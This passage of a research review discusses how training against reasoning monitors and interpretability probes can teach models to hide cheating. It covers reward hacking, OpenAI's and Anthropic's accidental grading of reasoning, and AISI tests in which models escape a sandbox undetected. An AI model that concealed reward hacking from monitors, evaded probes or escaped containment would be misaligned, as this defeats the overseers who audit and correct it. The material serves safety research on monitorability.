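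Yan and Hewitt's remedy is to give the model a description of what the reward seems to favor. After a training run, they show another language model a sample of answers with their rewards and ask it to write this description. They test eight candidates by showing each to an untrained model, and keep the one that raises its reward most. Then they train again from the start. For half of the samples, the model sees the description while writing but is trained to produce the same text without it. The monitor then caught 85 percent of the wrong conduct, up from 18 percent. One model even wrote in its reasoning that it needed to produce a buggy solution.

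This exposes misconduct but prevents little of it, since the models still did the wrong thing 79 percent of the time. The monitor also raised more false alarms, particularly about control models in the task with Gemini and Claude. A developer who has an accurate description of a faulty reward could repair the reward instead. The method seems most useful where the description is good enough that a model's output mentions the problem but nobody has read the description closely, or where the fault is hard to fix.

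It is also unclear whether the new reasoning guides the model or merely accompanies what it would have done anyway. Yan and Hewitt tested this by giving the trained models' reasoning to an untrained model and having it write the answer. In programming, the new reasoning made the untrained model write faulty programs 28 percentage points more often than the old reasoning did. In the length task, there was almost no difference, because the old reasoning, with its long lists of topics, already made the answers too long.

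### Conditions for honesty and concealment

The penalties worked best where honesty was easy. In the lie detector experiment, a truthful answer was always available and always earned 1. A programming agent earns nothing for an honest attempt that fails. If it solves a share $s$ of problems honestly, and a share $u$ of its cheats get past the monitor, then under OpenAI's reward (and ignoring false alarms) cheating pays when

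$$u > s$$

Suppose the monitor misses 5 percent of cheats, so cheating is rewarded 5 percent of the time. On a problem the agent can solve half the time, honest work brings ten times as much reward on average as cheating. On one it solves once in a hundred tries, cheating brings five times as much as honest work. Training would then favor honest work on easy problems and concealed cheating on hard ones, which could be why OpenAI's penalized model both solved more problems and kept cheating. Baker and colleagues don't report results by difficulty, so this is only a guess. As the written reasoning shows fewer signs of cheating, the monitor misses more cheats, and cheating starts to bring more reward than honest work on easier problems too.

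Concealment also depends on how much the learner can search. DPO on fixed pairs, a strong KL penalty and the first part of OpenAI's training run all allowed little search, and none produced much concealment, whereas long runs with a weak KL penalty did. Accidents at two companies partly show how much training pressure a real model can take before it starts to conceal.

In *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, OpenAI disclosed in May 2026 that some of its graders had been able to read the reasoning they were supposed to ignore. The error affected several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still aims not to grade reasoning. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* says that Anthropic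 had made a similar mistake in 8 percent of the training episodes for three of its models.

Redwood Research, a safety organization that saw a draft of OpenAI's post, mostly agreed with it. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the faulty grader scored only 1.5 percent of the training samples. Letting the grader read the reasoning had no easily measured effect on its scores, and the model's results on OpenAI's tests of monitorability stayed about the same. Redwood's reviewer said this evidence removed about 80 percent of the concern the news would otherwise have caused.

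The remaining concern is rare statements. Suppose the model wrote about wanting power in one in a thousand graded samples and lost reward only in those. The average score and test results would barely change, but the model might learn to stop writing such things. The reviewer put the chance of this at perhaps 3 percent. However, frontier training runs are so large that even a tiny share of one can involve more reinforcement learning than most published experiments on concealment. OpenAI ran experiments on this, and the reasoning didn't change in the ways they measured, even though all but one of the experiments had more affected samples than any released model. But different features of reasoning probably change at different speeds, and nobody has published such a test for rare admissions of bad intent.

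The reviewer also thought that spillover from outputs, or training new models on text from older ones, could easily matter more than the accident did. Later work at OpenAI gives some support to the second worry. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that both reinforcement learning and model-written training data can make a model better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. A model with more of that control would probably start leaving things out under less pressure.

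## The cost of training on the tools used for auditing

A developer who penalizes the thoughts that a probe detects may also want that probe, or a similar one, to check the finished model. If training has taught the model to get past it, the check will fail. Eliezer Yudkowsky had this problem in mind in his 2022 warning about detectors of bad thoughts. "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability," he wrote, in a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz reprints in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025). (The exception that Byrnes makes for brain-like designs does not cover today's language models.)

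### The most forbidden technique

Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, turned the warning into a rule. A model produces an output X by some method M, and its developers study M with a technique T. Under this rule, they may train on X but never on M or T. He calls breaking the rule "the most forbidden technique", because developers use T to detect misbehavior, and training on T teaches the model to defeat it.

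In an OpenAI experiment, a programming agent trained against a monitor stopped writing about its cheating but kept cheating. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research saw this as a warning about monitors that stay fixed during training. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks a monitor that keeps changing would have essentially the same effect. The evidence so far is against him for monitors that read activations. After a model was trained against a constantly refitted harmfulness probe, new probes could still read its activations, though only in short runs.

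Developers can also put pressure on reasoning without rewarding it. Suppose they read a model's reasoning, find it exploiting a bug in a programming task, and fix the bug. This removes a cheat the monitor can detect but leaves those it can't, so the next model may learn those instead. OpenAI's researchers acknowledged this possibility but said they had not yet found evidence of it. Taken literally, the rule would forbid developers to act on anything a monitor finds. Mowshowitz's position is closer to allowing a limited amount of this pressure, applied carefully.

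He expects companies to be tempted to train on the reasoning too much, because doing so makes a model look better in the short term and shorter reasoning costs less. Users also like to read the reasoning, so companies want it to be presentable. He suggests having a separate step decide how much of the reasoning to show, instead of training the reasoning itself to be presentable.

Following the rule doesn't guarantee a working monitor either. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, pointed out that a sufficiently smart deceptive model could leave its deception out of its reasoning.

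### What an untouched test is worth

Critics of training on internal states want to keep interpretability tools as a test set, used to examine a model but never to train it. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* cites an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as a source for this plan. A commenter in the debate offered a simple way to estimate how useful such a test is.

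Suppose a company trains new models until one passes its audit. Each model has a probability $p_a$ of being aligned, $p_c$ of being misaligned and caught, and $p_u$ of being misaligned and missed. The company discards the models it catches, so the one it keeps is misaligned with probability

$$\frac{p_u}{1 - p_c}$$

If the three probabilities are 50, 40 and 10 percent, this is 10/60, or about 17 percent.

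Now suppose the company trains against the detector instead. A share $x$ of the models that the audit would have caught become undetectable, and the rest become aligned. The chance of ending up with a misaligned model is then $p_u + x\,p_c$, which is lower than before only if

$$x < \frac{p_u}{1 - p_c}$$

In this example, training on the detector is better only if the training hides fewer than one in six of the models that the detector would otherwise have caught. A company has more to lose by training on a better detector. With one that catches 49 percent and misses 1 percent, the limit drops to one in 51.

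This calculation assumes the company can retrain from scratch as many times as it needs, which is unrealistic for the largest models. Even if the audit is never used in training, retraining until a model passes selects somewhat for misaligned models that the audit misses. The chance of ending up with one rises from 10 percent with a single training run to 17 percent.

### Nanda's defense

In February 2026, Neel Nanda replied to people who considered the whole research area off limits. He argues that every training signal is a proxy for what the designers want, and that training always puts pressure on the proxy. By convention, people accept training on behavior and reject training on written reasoning, and few have bothered to train on activations. Nanda sees no fundamental reason to allow training on behavior but forbid it on internal states. Internal states might also reveal things that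 behavior can't, such as whether a model did something for the right reasons or only because it detected that someone was watching.

Nanda also thinks a readout can be useful without being unbreakable. Gradient descent usually finds the easiest change that improves the score. The readout has to be very robust if breaking it is the only way for a model to score well. If the model can also score well by behaving as intended, the readout only has to be harder to evade than the intended behavior is to learn. The model in the lie detector experiment had that option, but a programming agent doesn't when it can't solve the problem. Nanda says his own work on concept ablation fine-tuning, which removes unwanted concepts from a model's activations during training, suggests that the approach works to some extent.

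Nanda considers the loss of the test set the strongest objection, but he doubts that interpretability is a good test yet. He doesn't trust any existing lie detector. Anthropic had only recently begun to mention interpretability in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models, and he regarded those uses as experimental, with no safety claim depending on them. If he is right, developers would lose little by training on these tools now. But by the calculation above, the loss grows as the tools improve, so his argument supports doing the research now more than using the method later. Nanda is mainly defending the research, and he says he doesn't know whether using internal states to train frontier models would be good on balance.

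One critic replied that Nanda had misdescribed the complaint, and said the actual complaint was that Goodfire plans to sell frontier companies help with training on internal states. Nanda said he was pretty sure, from talking to Goodfire, that this wasn't its main plan. The critic still wondered where the company's investors expected their profits to come from.

Another commenter observed that a reward model is basically a probe on a network's last layer, and that companies have used reward models for years without any obvious harm to interpretability. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a reward model is normally a separate network, so the model in training can't raise its score by changing the activations that the reward model uses.

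### Goodfire's intentional design

Goodfire begins its defense with a different use of interpretability, which it calls intentional design. Developers would look at what a model is about to learn from each training example and choose which parts to keep. In Goodfire's example, the model does arithmetic while talking like a pirate, and ordinary training on that text would teach it to do both.

To separate the two, Goodfire uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, such as one for pirate speech. The score for feature $i$ over a text of $T$ tokens is

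$$s_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_{i,t}\,(d_i \cdot g_t)$$

where $f_{i,t}$ is how active the feature is at token $t$, $d_i$ is its direction among the activations, and $g_t$ is the gradient there. A large score, positive or negative, means that the update would affect the feature strongly. In this example the affected features also included encouraging language and transitional phrases that begin with "So", which nobody meant to teach.

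Goodfire says that deleting the pirate directions from the gradient fails, because the text still rewards talking like a pirate and the model finds another way to represent it. It says other algorithms do work, and groups them under the principle of "not fighting backprop" (backpropagation, which computes the gradients). Its main example is the training run that reduced hallucinations, although the frozen copy in that run gave the model no incentive to evade the probes.

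Goodfire also argues that intentional design would give interpretability researchers a clear measure of progress, which is whether their tools make training produce the intended results. Such a measure would be useful, but a tool could do well on it and still fail to detect that a model is hiding something.

### Proposed compromises

Goodfire concedes that using the same tools for training and auditing creates a tension, and suggests using different tools for each. Training tools have to use little compute because they run constantly. An audit before release happens once, so it can use tools that need more compute, such as activation oracles, which are models that answer questions about another model's activations. Goodfire calls its solutions hypothetical and says they would need extensive testing before anyone used them on a frontier model.

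The main difficulty is that the most successful tools so far share an assumption about how networks represent concepts, so a model that violates it to get past one tool may get past the others too. In the toxicity experiments, probes not used in training still worked fairly well afterwards, but they were the same kind as the probes used in training. Nanda says he doesn't know whether training against a probe would break activation oracles.

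One commenter would allow training on internal states only once, at the very end, and would keep a copy of the model from before that step. The reasoning draws on natural selection. If developers alternate between training for ability and training with the interpretability tools, the ability training keeps creating new bad behavior, and the other training removes only what the tools detect. After many rounds, the surviving behavior is well hidden. A single round at the end leaves no time for this selection. Developers would run their evaluations on the earlier version and trust the later one no more than the earlier one. For high-stakes work they might run both together, on the theory that the later version is unlikely to have worse intentions.

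The commenter offered no experiment and doubted that a company would shut down both models if it caught the earlier one misbehaving. The theory about intentions is also uncertain. In the 20-question quiz about overriding tests, the model trained against a deception probe approved of cheating more often than the original model did. But it was also learning its task during that training, which this proposal forbids.

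Nanda suggests being selective about the training targets. He guesses that using internal states to teach a model to write tidier code or adapt to a user's culture would do little damage to audits, but that training against reward hacking might make deception in general harder to detect. The general deception probe drifted in the reward hacking experiments, which gives some support to his guess about deception, though some drift also occurred without a probe in the reward.

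Another possibility is to repair the damage afterwards. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, add a stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. They measure this by mutual information, the amount by which knowing the reasoning $C$ reduces uncertainty about the output $O$:

$$I(C; O) = H(O) - H(O \mid C)$$

Suppose a model cheats half the time. The mutual information between its reasoning and whether it cheats is 0 if it writes the same reasoning either way, and 1 bit if the reasoning always reveals whether it is about to cheat.

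The method needs no monitor and no labels. Bakker and Anwar tried it on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable, one through compression, one through training against a monitor and one through fine-tuning on synthetic documents. It improved monitorability in all three. In models without this problem, monitors and probes became better at predicting unsafe responses. The formula alone doesn't guarantee these gains, because a model could reason in a private code that is just as informative about the output but that a monitor couldn't read. The method breaks Mowshowitz's rule as written, since it trains on reasoning, but it doesn't reward the model for leaving out an admission.

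### What companies do

OpenAI still aims not to grade reasoning. Redwood Research reports that OpenAI discovered it had done so accidentally after it built a system to detect such errors automatically and ran it on past training runs. Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind, would be very surprised if anyone used activations to train a frontier model in the near future. He expects adapting the training systems to be painful, though a commenter estimated it would take a few days.

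Anthropic has made more than one mistake with reasoning. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists three:

- With Opus 4, the company seems to have been unclear about whether it wanted to avoid training on reasoning at all.
- With Opus 4.6, a technical error exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01 percent of samples, concentrated near the end of training.
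- The separate error that affected about 8 percent of episodes involved Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

Anthropic's risk report did not rely much on monitoring reasoning, so Redwood doesn't take these errors as typical of the company's safety work. Redwood thinks they were avoidable, though. Checking 100 random inputs to the graders would probably have caught the largest error. If the person checking knew what to look for, the chance of missing it would have been $0.92^{100}$, about 1 in 4,000. The same check would have missed the 0.01 percent error at least 99 percent of the time. Redwood also suggests an automatic test that changes only the reasoning in a sample and checks whether the score changes.

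Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood guesses that Anthropic's models write down much less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, and that training is largely responsible. Anthropic's models don't sharply separate thinking from answering, so he suspects that spillover from training on the answers matters more than the accidents do.

Such losses may harm audits more than everyday monitoring. Redwood's reviewer thinks that if a model has learned not to mention bad goals, its reasoning would probably still reveal an attempt to do something harmful. A monitor would then work about as well as before, but an auditor looking for bad goals would find less evidence of them.

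### How much now rests on monitoring

*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) draws on 25 interviews with experts and reports that the safety of advanced AI increasingly depends on auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a typical arrangement, in which one frontier model reviews another's actions and written reasoning.

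In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties this depends on are weakening, some faster than they had expected. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news summary of their work, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes without writing out any steps, up from a previous best of about 6 minutes. Newer models are also better at omitting specified content from their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

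AISI also asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45 percent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. AISI had turned off the Mythos model's safeguards, and these figures exclude refusals, which made up 64 percent of that model's episodes. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

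AISI still considers monitors useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. Pachocki and colleagues call monitorability a core pillar of OpenAI's safety cases (its arguments that a system is safe enough), but they also expect reasoning to become harder to monitor. They found that stronger base models and some architecture changes let a model do more without written reasoning. Auditors may therefore depend more on activations, in which case losing those readouts by training on them would do more harm.
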